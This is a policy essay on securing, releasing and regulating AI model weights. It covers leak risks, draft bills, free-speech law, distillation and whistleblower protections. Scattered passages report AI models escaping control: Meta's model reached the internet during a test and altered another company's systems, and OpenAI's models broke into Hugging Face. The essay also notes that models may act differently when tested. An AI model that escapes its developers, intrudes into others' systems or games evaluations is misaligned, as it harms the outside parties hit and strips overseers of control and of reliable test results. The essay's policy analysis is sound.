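The evidence on biological weapons consists more of precautions than of demonstrated harm. Casper and colleagues note that Google, Anthropic and OpenAI all reported in 2025 that their models were approaching critical risk thresholds. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it added stricter safeguards, including protections against theft of the weights, because it could not rule out that the model would help people with basic scientific training make biological weapons. OpenAI took a similar precaution with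 ChatGPT agent two months later, though neither company claimed to have shown that its model had reached the relevant threshold.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, worries that biology favours the attacker. In a July 2026 post for Anthropic, he wrote that a sufficiently capable model might help someone weaponise a virus quickly, while developing and distributing a defence would take years even in the best case. He presented this as a question to test, not an established fact. AISI likewise warned against using its hacking results to draw conclusions about other abilities.

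The claim that current models could do grave harm is well supported for attacks on weakly defended computers and less certain for biology. It is also stronger for closed frontier models than for open-weight models, so it is a better argument against leaking weights than against publishing most of the weights that developers release today.

### Why a laboratory may guard its weights too little

A laboratory that loses control of its weights loses sales and part of its lead over rivals, but it does not normally pay for the damage when a criminal uses the model to attack a hospital. Economists call such a cost to outsiders an externality, and they expect companies to spend too little on preventing it.

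Suppose a security measure costs $30 million a year and cuts the annual chance of a leak from 3% to 1%. (These figures are invented.) If a leak would cost the laboratory $1 billion, the measure saves it an expected $20 million a year, so the laboratory has no financial reason to buy the measure. If the leak would also cost everyone else $4 billion, the measure saves society an expected $100 million a year, more than three times its price.

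As a model ages, its developer's reasons for protecting the weights can fade faster than the danger of a leak. A two-year-old model may have little commercial value left, but unless defences have improved, it can be just as useful to a criminal as on the day it was released.

Courts could close part of the gap by holding developers liable for the harm their models cause. But Mishcon de Reya notes that no precedent establishes whether a company is negligent if it releases a frontier open-weight model that someone later uses in a large attack. A victim would also have to trace the attack to a particular model and then to whoever released it.

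MIRI argues on moral grounds that developers should not be allowed to impose extreme risks on a public that has not consented to them. It expects competition to make the problem worse, since a laboratory that stops to improve its security may fall behind one that doesn't.

Nobody appears to have measured how much laboratories underspend on security. They already have strong reasons to protect files that are very expensive to produce, and LLaMA is weak evidence of how a company guards a model it means to keep, because Meta shared it widely under a research licence. Some laboratories may also be unable to protect their weights even if they want to. *Response to OSTP on AI Action Plan* (2025), by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, asked the US government to work with developers to improve the security they could achieve. If a company cannot afford the security needed to keep out a foreign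 intelligence service, a legal duty won't fix that, though government help might.

### Anthropic's proposals

The debate intensified in July 2026, when Kimi K3 came close to matching the best American models at a fraction of the cost. While the Trump administration considered restrictions on Chinese open models, dozens of companies, including Nvidia, Microsoft and OpenAI, signed a joint letter asking Washington not to restrict open weights. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026), Anthropic was the most prominent company that did not sign.

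Amodei replied that Anthropic had never called for a ban and that open-weight models without dangerous capabilities are "a public good". He argued that banning American businesses from using Chinese models would not stop terrorists or criminals, because they are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. He proposed that the government keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment out of China, crack down on large-scale distillation, and require safety tests for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed.

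Only the testing requirement would directly affect a developer about to publish its weights. The other two measures would slow the training of powerful models in China, whether or not anyone published them. Amodei conceded that testing would have to be global to work, so even the Chinese government would need to take part.

In October 2026 Politico reported that Anthropic had shown members of Congress a draft bill. Under the draft, the government could block the release or use of a model only to prevent a foreseeable and imminent disaster that would kill or seriously hurt more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The disaster would have to come from biological weapons, cyberattacks or models that escape their developers' control. The Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge in Washington to halt the model, and no other agency could suspend it, according to CNA's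 *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*.

Outside evaluators would review the developers regularly and report any imminent risk to the Commerce Department within 72 hours. The framework behind the bill covers only developers of very large models with annual AI revenue above $500 million or an annual AI research budget above $1 billion, according to the law firm Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026).

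The word "imminent" is hard to reconcile with the argument from irreversibility. If someone discovers a year after a model's release how to make it much more dangerous, the risk may not have been imminent when a judge could still have prevented publication. A narrow test does protect developers from officials who would block models on vague suspicion. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a rival bill in the House.

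Anthropic sells access to closed models, so it could gain from rules that burden developers of open ones. The exemption for smaller companies partly addresses that concern. Mishcon de Reya thinks an exemption is the right structure but would not let AI laboratories alone set the thresholds.

### MIRI's proposals

MIRI would put the burden of proof on the developer. It argued in its 2024 submission that a developer should publish weights only if one can be confident that doing so won't cause significant harm. Before publication, a skilled outside evaluator should have tried every feasible way of improving the model and still failed to get meaningful help with a dangerous task.

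MIRI acknowledged that even this would not settle the matter, because testers may miss an ability, a model may recognise that it is being tested and behave differently, and later fine-tuning may add an ability that the tests had ruled out. Applied strictly, the standard could block the release of nearly every powerful model. MIRI accepted that its concerns did not yet apply to the models of 2024, and it saw the benefit to outside safety researchers as a reason to keep those models relatively open. For later models, it suggested government funding for controlled access, so that researchers could study a model's internals without obtaining a copy of the weights.

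MIRI also warned against setting a computing-power threshold and never changing it. It estimated that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, if a model takes 10^26 operations to train today, a model with the same performance would take about 1.25 × 10^25 in two years, well below a limit set at 10^26. MIRI therefore wanted a regulator that could lower thresholds quickly.

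*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) goes much further. It proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and monitor those above 10^22. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100 chips outside a monitored facility. The plan would stop anyone from creating the most dangerous weights, so nobody would need to guard them, but it requires a level of political agreement that its proponents say does not exist yet.

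American law may also limit the milder options. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) says the First Amendment probably does not protect weights themselves, but classifies a restriction on releasing open models as an administrative prior restraint, a rule that stops speech before publication.

### Including open models in federal review

The voluntary federal review that President Trump ordered in June 2026 leaves out open-weight models. Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*, reported that officials told AI companies on 4 August that they were considering adding them. Mark MacCarthy of Georgetown University argued in Tech Policy Press that officials should do so. Meta's closed model Muse Spark 1.1 had reached the internet during a security test and altered another company's systems. Meta planned to publish the weights of the next version, and MacCarthy saw no sense in letting that version skip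 the review because its weights would be public.

The Washington Examiner's *Trump’s AI exemption isn’t an oversight gap. It’s a national security masterstroke* defends the exemption by arguing that a review can examine a closed model under controlled conditions, while an open one "begins a different life once published". MacCarthy answers that the possibility of removing safeguards is no reason to leave them out. A better answer is to test the model without its safeguards. DeepSeek adopted a policy in December 2026 of testing models intended for download with its online service's protections switched off, according to Exame's *IA chinesa pode barrar o download de suas tecnologias mais avançadas* (2026). Under that policy, a model approved for DeepSeek's own website is not automatically approved for download.

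The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, proposed by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, would require developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations to take part in an Energy Department testing programme before release. Developers that refused would face daily fines. They would also have to hand over their weights on request, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. The weights could then leak from one more place, and MIRI has pointed out that weights tend to be safer when fewer places hold them.

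### Who should bear the duty

A legislator who accepts that freely available weights would be dangerous must still decide whom to regulate. The law could require laboratories to improve their security, punish the person who leaks the weights, or restrict those who host and use the leaked copy. The case for each option depends on that danger and on further assumptions that differ among the three.

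A legal duty to secure weights makes sense if laboratories protect them too little and better protection would prevent leaks. Better security can stop even an insider who is willing to go to prison, and it also helps prevent accidental leaks. Illinois has already passed a law imposing such a duty. In Congress, Representative Nathaniel Moran's AI Incident Reporting Act would make developers report theft of weights to the Commerce Department within seven days of discovering it, according to Gladewater Mirror's *Moran introduces AI Incident Reporting Act to keep tabs on artificial intelligence*. A bill from Senators Todd Young and Mark Kelly would have the National Security Agency write guidance on protecting weights from foreign theft, according to ExecutiveGov's *Senators Introduce AI Security Readiness Act*. Reports and guidance should help other laboratories learn from a theft, but neither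 bill appears to force a careless laboratory to fix its security. A security duty also wouldn't stop a company from choosing to publish its weights, so that would need a separate rule on releases.

Harsher punishment for leaking weights makes sense only if it deters people whom existing penalties do not. The case for it doesn't depend on laboratories being careless, since a well-run company can still have a disloyal employee. But trade secret thieves already risk a decade or more in prison, so longer sentences would probably add little deterrence. Trade secret law may not cover an engineer who uploads weights in protest, because she may not intend anyone to benefit economically. A specific offence could close that gap, but it would have to be narrow enough to exclude a colleague who reports a failed safety test.

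MacCarthy would ban models that fail a safety assessment and enforce the ban against sites like Hugging Face and cloud companies like Amazon, Google and Microsoft. *Policy Approaches*, from NTIA, the US agency that advises the president on telecommunications, lists the related option of licensing companies that receive weights. Both ideas rest on the assumption that most would-be users depend on a few large companies for the weights or the computing power to run them.

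That assumption is hard to reconcile with the claim that release is irreversible. If every criminal already has a copy, it is too late to take the file off Hugging Face. A host ban is useful only if it can still make a model harder to use, as it can with the largest models. Hardly anyone can run those at home, so a cloud company can refuse service even to someone who has the file. A small model that runs on a laptop is much harder to control. Hosts would also struggle to recognise retrained copies, and Casper and colleagues list tracing a model's origin as an open technical problem.

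Legal limits are best applied first to the laboratory, because it can act while there is still only one file to guard. Rules for hosts would be a useful second barrier for very large models. The case for harsher penalties for individual leakers is the weakest of the three.

### Whether the law can stop a determined leaker

No study appears to have measured whether the law deters people from leaking weights. Criminologists generally find that the chance of being caught matters more to potential offenders than the length of the sentence. Laboratories therefore have some power to deter insiders, since good access records can narrow the suspects to a few people, but much less power to deter anonymous outsiders.

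Linwei Ding copied Google's files while the Economic Espionage Act was in force, so the law did not deter him. One conviction can't show how many other engineers it did deter. A person who believes that the public must have a model may be willing to go to prison for releasing it, and a hacker working for a foreign government can expect that government to protect him. Mishcon de Reya argues that restricting weights does very little against anyone who can steal them or pay to train a similar model, and that keeping weights closed may delay the long-term outcome without changing it.

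Supporters of legal limits can reply that most leakers are not so determined. A clear warning or a modest technical barrier might well have stopped the customer's employee who leaked Mistral's model. A foreign government may also need help from an insider who lives in the United States and has a career to lose. MacCarthy compares the objection to the slogan that if guns are outlawed, only outlaws will have guns. Governments ban guns anyway, he says, and a banned model would become as unattractive to ordinary users as anything else on the dark web. The comparison has limits because, unlike a gun, a single copy of a model can supply users worldwide.

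Delaying the spread of a frontier model's weights is worthwhile because it gives defenders time to repair their systems. AISI found that recent open-weight models trailed the best closed ones in hacking by four to seven months. Defenders would lose that time if a new frontier model's weights leaked on the day of its release. A law could preserve it in most cases without stopping every leak.

A frontier model stolen by a government might also spread less than one leaked publicly, because the government would have good reason to keep it secret. Criminals might then never get it. But this does little to address Amodei's main fear, which is that an authoritarian government will gain military superiority through AI.

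American rules also do nothing to stop developers elsewhere from publishing equally dangerous models. NTIA warned that the risks would persist unless other countries able to build such models restricted them too. China has shown some signs of doing so. In October 2026 its Commerce Ministry proposed banning the export of AI tools that can attack critical infrastructure or government networks, and Ding and Anderson report that Alibaba released its latest flagship Qwen model without the weights. MacCarthy thinks the United States would have more influence over such decisions if it required every model sold there to pass the same safety review. That influence might persuade a Chinese company to withhold its own weights, but it would not stop a Chinese intelligence agency from stealing Anthropic's.

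## The case against legal limits on sharing weights

Opponents of legal limits argue that a ban on sharing weights would violate free speech, wouldn't work, and would leave the strongest models in too few hands. Nearly all of them are defending developers that want to publish their own weights. Defending someone who leaks a laboratory's weights requires a further argument, because the laboratory never agreed to publish them.

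### Free speech and prior restraint

The First Amendment to the US Constitution bars the government from "abridging the freedom of speech". Courts are especially suspicious of prior restraints, which are government orders or licensing rules that stop speech before publication. A prior restraint may keep readers from ever learning what was withheld, whereas if prosecutors charge a newspaper after it prints a story, readers have already seen the story and a jury can decide whether printing it was a crime.

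In 1971 the Nixon administration asked the courts to stop the *New York Times* and the *Washington Post* from printing the Pentagon Papers, a classified history of the Vietnam War. The Supreme Court refused, and Justice Potter Stewart wrote that he could not say publication would "surely result in direct, immediate, and irreparable damage" to the country. Lawyers have treated his phrase as the test for blocking publication ever since.

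In 1979, a federal judge in Wisconsin found the danger great enough to block a magazine, *The Progressive*, from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. The government dropped the case after a newspaper printed a letter containing much of the same information, so no higher court reviewed the order.

*United States v. Progressive* is a weak precedent for restricting AI. Mark and Scher, who favour restricting dangerous models, point out that the government had direct evidence of what a hydrogen bomb does, while in 2025 nobody had demonstrated comparable destruction by AI. OpenAI's models have since broken into Hugging Face, but an intrusion into one company is far less destructive than a hydrogen bomb.

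### Whether weights are speech

The First Amendment may not cover weights at all, because they are numbers for a computer to process, unlike the article that *The Progressive* wanted to print for people to read.

The closest cases concern encryption software, whose export the American government restricted in the 1990s. Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student in mathematics at Berkeley, wanted to publish his encryption program, Snuffle, and a paper explaining it. The State Department refused permission for both, according to Lawfare, a website on law and national security. Bernstein sued, and a district court held that source code, the form of a program that people write and read, was speech.

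An appeals court agreed in 1999, but did not extend its reasoning to object code, the translated version that a machine runs. It then withdrew its opinion to rehear the case, and the government loosened its encryption rules before the rehearing. *Bernstein* binds no other court, despite its fame.

Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio who wanted to post encryption programs on his website, won a more durable ruling in 2000. Another appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. The court added that judges should consider what the code can do when they weigh the government's reasons for controlling it.

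This qualification mattered a year later in a case involving the hacker magazine *2600*, which had posted DeCSS, the DVD-unlocking program that Andrew Bunner reposted. An appeals court in New York accepted that code could be speech but still upheld an order to take the program down, because the law targeted the program's ability to unlock discs, not any idea it expressed.

Mark and Scher conclude that the First Amendment probably protects the code that engineers write to train a model but not the resulting weights. Engineers read and debate training code, but nobody discusses trillions of weights one by one, and the weights are instructions to a machine, much like object code. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* similarly argues that a law against transferring dangerous weights is aimed at what they enable, not what they express, which is "generally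 nothing".

Another article on Lawfare argues the opposite, that language models are models of expressive activity and so have a strong claim to count as "pure speech" themselves. It concedes that the point is contestable. Although it is hard to say what idea a particular set of weights expresses, a language model exists mainly to produce text, which makes it a more natural candidate for protection than a DVD unlocker. A court could also take a middle position and give weights some protection as a tool that people use to speak.

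The Supreme Court has not decided any of this. MIRI's summary of the Mark and Scher paper, *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (Mark, 2025), calls the analysis a starting point and says the subject is outside the supervising team's expertise.

Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, also treats the question as unsettled, and argues that any system for licensing weights should include speech protections anyway. According to Dog Shirt Daily's *A Great Molasses Flood Update*, he regards export control as the government's only realistic tool today, and one with few checks. He worries that if the government won a lawsuit, it could restrict models with little to stop it, and that if it lost, it would for now be unable to regulate the release of weights at all, and Congress might lose the energy to write a better law.

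### Safeguards for a licensing rule

American courts have long experience of licensing rules for speech, mostly from disputes over film censors and parade permits. From those cases Mark and Scher draw four safeguards:

- **Clear standards.** The rule must set out the grounds for approval and refusal, so that an official cannot turn down a developer he happens to dislike.
- **Prompt decisions.** A long delay can do as much damage as a refusal.
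- **Judicial review.** The developer must be able to challenge a refusal in court.
- **The burden of proof.** The government must justify a refusal. The developer doesn't have to prove that it deserves permission.

MIRI's 2024 proposal conflicts with the last safeguard because it would require a developer to show that its weights were safe to publish. Anthropic's draft bill comes closer to meeting it, because the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal judge before halting a model. The June 2026 export letter to Anthropic would fall short of the first safeguard because it gave no details of the security concern. Promptness may be the hardest safeguard to provide, since a careful test takes time and a model may be at the frontier for only a few months.

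A licensing rule might not need these safeguards if a court found it "content-neutral", meaning that it regulates how people communicate rather than what they say. The government would then only have to show that the rule was substantially related to an important interest. A rule that depended on whether a model writes instructions for biological weapons might be content-based, in which case the government would have to show that it was narrowly tailored to a compelling interest.

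Mark and Scher think a rule could survive even this stricter test. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court upheld a ban on training designated terrorist groups, even in peaceful conflict resolution. The government didn't have to prove that either group in the case was planning an imminent attack on the United States.

The First Amendment would therefore probably allow a narrow licensing rule for dangerous models. The free speech argument is much stronger against a vague rule, or one that officials apply in secret. The argument's practical force also depends on whether officials obey the courts. The LessWrong post *the once and future fable 5* (2026) predicts that sufficiently unacceptable rulings on AI "will get worked around, overridden or ignored".

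### Publishing somebody else's secret

Bernstein and Junger sued over programs they wanted to publish themselves, and nobody accused them of stealing anything. The leading case on unlawfully obtained material is *Bartnicki v. Vopper* (2001). During a pay dispute between a Pennsylvania school board and its teachers, somebody illegally recorded a mobile phone call between two union officials, one of whom talked about blowing off board members' front porches. An opponent of the union found the tape in his mailbox and gave it to the radio host Frederick Vopper, who broadcast it.

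The Supreme Court ruled by six votes to three that the First Amendment protected the broadcast, because Vopper had played no part in the recording and the call concerned a matter of public importance.

A journalist who publishes the results of a failed safety test received from a laboratory employee is in much the same position as Vopper, but a website that posts leaked weights has a much weaker claim. The Court left open whether its ruling would cover trade secrets, and two of the six justices in the majority wrote separately to stress how narrow it was. The public can also learn little directly from weights, since reading the file doesn't reveal whether the laboratory skipped a test.

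The California Supreme Court considered a similar argument in Bunner's case in 2003. It held that the First Amendment would not prevent a court from ordering him to take DeCSS down if the code was still a trade secret, because the code was technical information that contributed little to public debate. (Bunner won the following year only because the secret had already spread.)

*Bartnicki* protects a person who receives the material innocently, but not the person who took it. An engineer who uploads her employer's weights has broken her promise of confidentiality, and courts generally enforce such promises. Calling the weights speech may not protect her from criminal charges either. Mark and Scher cite a 2008 case in which an engineer charged with illegally exporting nuclear simulation software argued that code is speech, and the court let the charges stand.

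### How far open models trail closed ones

Another objection is that a ban is futile because people will soon be able to download an equally good model anyway. This objection is weaker the longer the lag between a closed model reaching some level of ability and an open-weight model matching it.

In July 2026, AISI estimated that open-weight models were four to seven months behind the leading models at hacking. Scott Alexander's *Open Questions On Open Weights*, on the blog Astral Codex Ten, estimates that the best open-weight model is about six months behind overall and has been for several years. Hedlin (2026) says in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* that the gap is narrowing.

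A single figure can hide large differences between tasks. In CAISI's tests, Kimi K3 was much further behind the best American models at exploiting flaws in Chrome than at attacking a simulated company network.

The lag limits how much time a ban on leaks can buy. Suppose a laboratory releases a closed model in January and the lag is four months, so that an equally capable open-weight model appears in May. If the closed model's weights leak on the day of release, criminals get its abilities four months early. Preventing the leak saves those four months and no more. With a lag of twelve months, preventing it saves a year. Later leaks do less damage:

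| When the weights leak | Time lost if the lag is four months | Time lost if the lag is twelve months |
|---|---|---|
| On the day of release | 4 months | 12 months |
| Three months after release | 1 month | 9 months |
| Six months after release | None | 6 months |

The loss is greater if the weights leak while the laboratory is still testing the model, because outside defenders have not yet had a chance to use it.

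The value of a delay depends on what defenders do with it. Suppose they use the new model to look for security flaws it could exploit, and repair half of the remaining flaws every three months (an invented rate). About 40% of the flaws would be left after four months, which is still plenty for attackers to work with, but only about 6% after a year. Even a year would do little for organisations that rarely update their systems.

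A ban on publishing open-weight models, by contrast, is meant to lengthen the lag. If American developers would match a closed model after four months and Chinese developers after six, an American ban would gain two months. If Chinese developers would match it first, the ban would gain nothing. Hedlin notes that most of the capable open-weight models are now Chinese, including GLM 5.3, Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8, so the second case is probably closer to the present. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) calls on policymakers to drop export controls that miss their aims and impose serious costs.

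### What distillation adds

Even if a laboratory keeps its weights secure, a rival can copy some of the model's abilities through distillation, which means training its own model on the first model's answers. In June 2026 Anthropic accused the Chinese company Alibaba of using about 25,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct nearly 29 million exchanges with Claude, according to the Atlantic Council, a think tank in Washington. That is an average of fewer than 1,200 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer could plausibly reach, so usage figures alone might not reveal that an account is fraudulent.

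Blocking Chinese companies by name doesn't stop them from obtaining AI through foreign subsidiaries. The Atlantic Council, citing the *Financial Times*, notes that Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent had subsidiaries in Singapore that obtained AI services from OpenAI and Google. The Pentagon lists all three companies as having likely links to the Chinese military, but export law did not restrict their subsidiaries' access to AI. Spyware companies have used the same method. After export controls restricted QuaDream, an Israeli firm, it set up a subsidiary abroad to reach European customers. The Atlantic Council proposes extending the controls to subsidiaries, resellers and investors rather than abandoning them.

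People also disagree about whether distillation is wrong. Klaassen (2026), in *The AI Model Distillation Paradox*, objects that Washington treats American laboratories' training on the world's writing as fair use, but calls Chinese laboratories' training on American models' outputs a "malicious attack".

Distillation shortens the lag, but weights still have value to a thief, because a distilled copy usually falls short of the original and takes considerable computing power to train. A rival also has to query a model to distil it, so secrecy protects a laboratory's unreleased models much better than the ones it sells to the public.

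### Whether to wait

The best reply to the claim that limits are futile is that even a short delay can be worth having. Alexander agrees that the lag between closed and open models is valuable, but he still opposes a ban for now. He argues that if the closed models are safe, people will have about six months to learn of a danger from them, and to prepare with their help, before open models pose it. He would wait until the first serious attack, after which he expects the government to act quickly. He notes that most bioterrorists have been very incompetent, and expects AI to make them slightly more capable before it makes them capable of causing a catastrophe.

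Alexander acknowledges the main risk, which is that bioterrorism is so rare, and AI is improving so fast, that a large attack may come without a smaller one first as a warning. A ban imposed after the first attack also would not remove models people had already downloaded. Waiting is therefore more reasonable for hacking, where he expects early damage to be expensive but survivable, than for biological weapons.

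It is a weak defense of leaking a frontier model to say that criminals would soon have had an equivalent one anyway. If an equivalent open-weight model is four months away, a leak gives both the public and criminals only four months of extra access. If it is a year away, the public gains more, but the leaker can no longer use that defense. The futility argument works better after a leak, because once thousands of people have downloaded the file, prosecuting another downloader does almost nothing to contain it.

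### Concentration of power

Many supporters of open weights fear that only a few companies and governments will have the strongest models. Alexander describes the choice as between "free yeomen" and "corporate serfs". A company that runs a closed model can raise its price, change its behaviour, refuse certain subjects or close a customer's account. These are ordinary commercial annoyances while customers have alternatives, but if most software, research and office work came to depend on a few such models, their owners would have great power over everyone else.

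Governments could use that dependence too, since three companies are easier to pressure than thousands of people who each have a copy. In June 2026 the Commerce Department made Anthropic withdraw two models with a single letter. The Cato Institute's *Open Source AI May Be a Solution, Not a Threat* warns that without open models a government could more easily interfere with people's access to information.

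A more serious fear is that a government or company that controlled AI systems could use force with fewer people's consent. Rulers have always needed soldiers, police and officials, who sometimes refuse orders, but AI might do much of their work. Supporters of open weights can answer Amodei's fear of authoritarian military superiority by pointing out that a democratic government or an American company could abuse such an advantage too.

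### The 2026 open letter

The joint letter in favour of open weights, NVIDIA's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), appeared on 24 July with 25 signatories, including Meta, Microsoft, IBM, Mozilla and Hugging Face. Its main argument is economic. Businesses and universities can build on an open-weight model without training their own. They can also keep control of their data and avoid being locked into one supplier. Competition then lowers prices and spreads the benefits.

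The signatories also argue that defenders need models of comparable ability to the advanced AI that attackers use. They say closed models can fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect, and that relying on a few of them creates "single points of failure". They concede that developers lose control of weights after release and that modified versions are hard to trace. They ask policymakers to give start-ups and researchers more computing power and to avoid "premature restrictions". CrowdStrike, which reported in October that hackers had used DeepSeek's model, was one of the original signatories.

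Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) dismisses the letter in *AI #179 Part 2* as a set of platitudes that suit the companies' commercial interests. Nvidia sells the chips that run open models, and Microsoft rents out computers to run them, so both could gain if the models became cheap. He quotes an AI researcher who sarcastically looks forward to the two companies giving away their own software. He takes the later signatures of OpenAI, Google and xAI as further evidence that signing required no sacrifice.

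The signatories' commercial motives don't make them wrong, any more than Anthropic's motives make its safety proposals wrong. Mowshowitz's criticism of the comparison with open-source software is more substantial. He argues that open software can be safer because many people examine it, but that this mostly doesn't apply to open weights. A programmer can find and correct a mistake by reading source code. Researchers can find faults in a set of weights by testing it, but they can't locate the error by reading billions of numbers.

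Open weights seem to increase competition. According to the Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models*, any company with servers can offer an open-weight model to customers, which pushes the model's price towards the cost of computing. It is less clear whether open weights also spread power, because a state or a cloud company has the chips to do far more with them than a citizen with a laptop. Alexander adds that people who download a model today can use it but cannot improve on it as a frontier laboratory could.

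The Manhattan Institute proposes a way to increase access without leaks. The leading laboratories want an exemption from competition law so that they can cooperate against theft and distillation. Under the proposal, they would in return have to publish capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, after independent tests of the risks. They now withhold even their older models, partly because they fear distillation.

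Of the arguments in this section, only the fear of concentrated power also applies to leaks of frontier weights. A right to publish one's own model does not spread the strongest models if their owners keep them closed. Someone who believes a laboratory is about to gain unchecked power therefore has a reason to want its weights released, even if the laboratory objects.

But a leak would be a poor remedy. It releases one model, which newer ones will probably surpass within months, while the laboratory keeps its staff, its chips and whatever it is training next. The laboratory would probably also respond by giving fewer employees and outside researchers access to its models. Foreign governments and large companies, which have the computing power to run the weights at scale, would gain more from them than ordinary users. A scheduled release of tested models would also reach ordinary users, and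 would continue with each new generation.

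## The case for protecting employees who disclose risks

People who report wrongdoing or danger at work are usually called whistleblowers. Supporters of protecting them at AI laboratories argue that employees see dangers early and that companies profit from their silence. American law mostly protects only people who report something illegal.

### Why employees stay silent

Employees run the tests, read the results and hear the arguments about whether to release the model, while outsiders usually see only what the company publishes. Bullock and Arnold (2025), in *Protecting AI Whistleblowers*, note that governments could also learn of risks from compulsory testing, outside audits and incident reports, but that the United States required almost none of these in mid-2025. California has since begun to require reports of serious incidents, but companies write these reports themselves.

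Bullock and Arnold point out that insiders are useful even to regulators with strong powers. Since 2012 the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American financial markets, has awarded more than $2.2 billion to over 444 whistleblowers, or roughly $5 million each. This is weaker evidence for protection without rewards, because the money probably persuaded some of them to come forward, and the main federal AI bill offers no rewards.

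A laboratory can keep its release date by hiding a bad test result. If an employee discloses the result, most of the benefit goes to the public, while she may lose her salary, her shares and her prospects at the few other companies that do similar work. So even an employee who cares about the public may decide to say nothing.

The law often protects employees who report suspected crimes. California protects those who report violations of any federal, state or local law to a government agency or inside the company, as Bullock and Arnold (2025) explain in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*. But much of what worries laboratory employees is legal, or at least not clearly illegal. In their article on the federal bill, Bullock and Arnold imagine a company that learns from a test that users can trick its new model into carrying out devastating cyberattacks. The company adds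 safeguards that its staff think are easy to evade, publicly misstates the test results and releases the model. After a disaster, a prosecutor might find a law that applies, but an employee deciding beforehand whether to report could not be sure that the company had broken one.

*Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) applies the same reasoning to the OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. If an employee had foreseen the escape and warned a government body, it is unclear whether the law would have protected her, because she would have been reporting a risk rather than an offence.

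In a letter published by Transparency International U.S. (2025), a coalition suggests that legal protection for employees who disclose risks might have saved a teenager's life. OpenAI's systems reportedly detected warning signs before he died, and the coalition says no employee would have been legally protected for reporting such concerns outside the company. The suggestion is speculative, since a report would have helped only if an employee had known of the warnings and somebody had acted in time.

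### OpenAI's exit agreements and the "Right to Warn"

In May 2024 the news site Vox revealed that OpenAI wanted departing employees to promise never to criticise the company, even on the basis of public facts, and not to mention that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused risked losing their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned. OpenAI's documents also let it exclude people from the share sales it arranged, which were normally the only way staff could sell their stakes because the company was private.

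Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher, refused to sign OpenAI's contract and put nearly $2 million at risk. After the press coverage, OpenAI apologised, said it had never taken back anyone's vested equity and promised not to enforce the terms. Bullock and Arnold observe that this did not change the law, so any laboratory could still offer a similar contract. A court might refuse to enforce one against a genuine whistleblower, but the threat of a lawsuit can keep people quiet even if the company would lose.

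The next month Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". Six of them signed anonymously, including all four who still worked at OpenAI. They asked AI companies to accept four commitments:

1. Companies would not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism about risks, or punish such criticism by withholding vested pay or equity.
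2. They would provide an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert organisation.
3. They would let current and former staff raise concerns with the public as well, provided that the staff protected trade secrets.
4. They would not retaliate against people who made confidential information about risks public after other routes had failed.

The last commitment is the hardest for a company to accept because it lets employees decide that the other routes have failed. The signatories limited it by saying that once a proper anonymous process existed, employees should use that first.

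### What the trade secret immunity covers

A useful warning may contain a trade secret, such as the method that made a model dangerous. Congress addressed part of this problem in 2016 by adding an immunity to federal trade secret law, at 18 U.S.C. 1833(b). The immunity applies to criminal charges and civil claims under both federal and state trade secret law.

To qualify, a person must disclose the secret in confidence to a federal, state or local official, or to a lawyer, and must do so solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. She may also include the secret in a court filing made under seal, which keeps it out of public view.

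If an engineer tells a state attorney general about a skipped safety test because she suspects her company broke the law by promising the test and not running it, the immunity covers any trade secrets in her report, even if she is wrong about the law. If she thinks the company's conduct was lawful but dangerous, the immunity doesn't apply, because she is not reporting a suspected violation. It doesn't cover a leak to a newspaper in either case, because a journalist is neither an official nor her lawyer and publication ends the secrecy.

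Even with the immunity, her employer can dismiss her or sue her for breach of contract unless another law forbids it. Congress also specified that the immunity does not excuse unlawful access to material, so she could not use it to defend logging in with a colleague's password.

In *Unum Group v. Loftus* (2016), an insurance company sued an employee who had taken documents from its offices and given them to his lawyer. The employee claimed the immunity, but a federal judge in Massachusetts refused to dismiss the case at the outset because the court did not yet have evidence of what he had taken or how he meant to use it. A whistleblower may therefore have to defend a lawsuit for some time before the immunity protects her.

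### The AI Whistleblower Protection Act

The main U.S. federal proposal, the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, would protect people who report dangers that are not illegal. Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, introduced it in May 2025 with two other Republicans and three Democrats. It would forbid employers to dismiss, demote, threaten, blacklist or otherwise punish people for certain disclosures.

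The bill protects current and former employees and independent contractors. It defines an employer as almost anyone in business who pays a person to work, and it defines AI broadly enough to include most machine learning. The bill would probably apply to a hospital that uses AI to read scans as well as to OpenAI.

The AI Whistleblower Protection Act may not protect some of the best-informed witnesses. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, warn that the bill could leave out evaluators whom laboratories contract to test their models. This gap seems to come from the bill's definition of an employer. If a laboratory hires a testing company, the testing company pays the evaluator, so the bill would stop that company from punishing her. But it does not clearly stop the laboratory from ending her access to the model or refusing to hire the testing company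 again.

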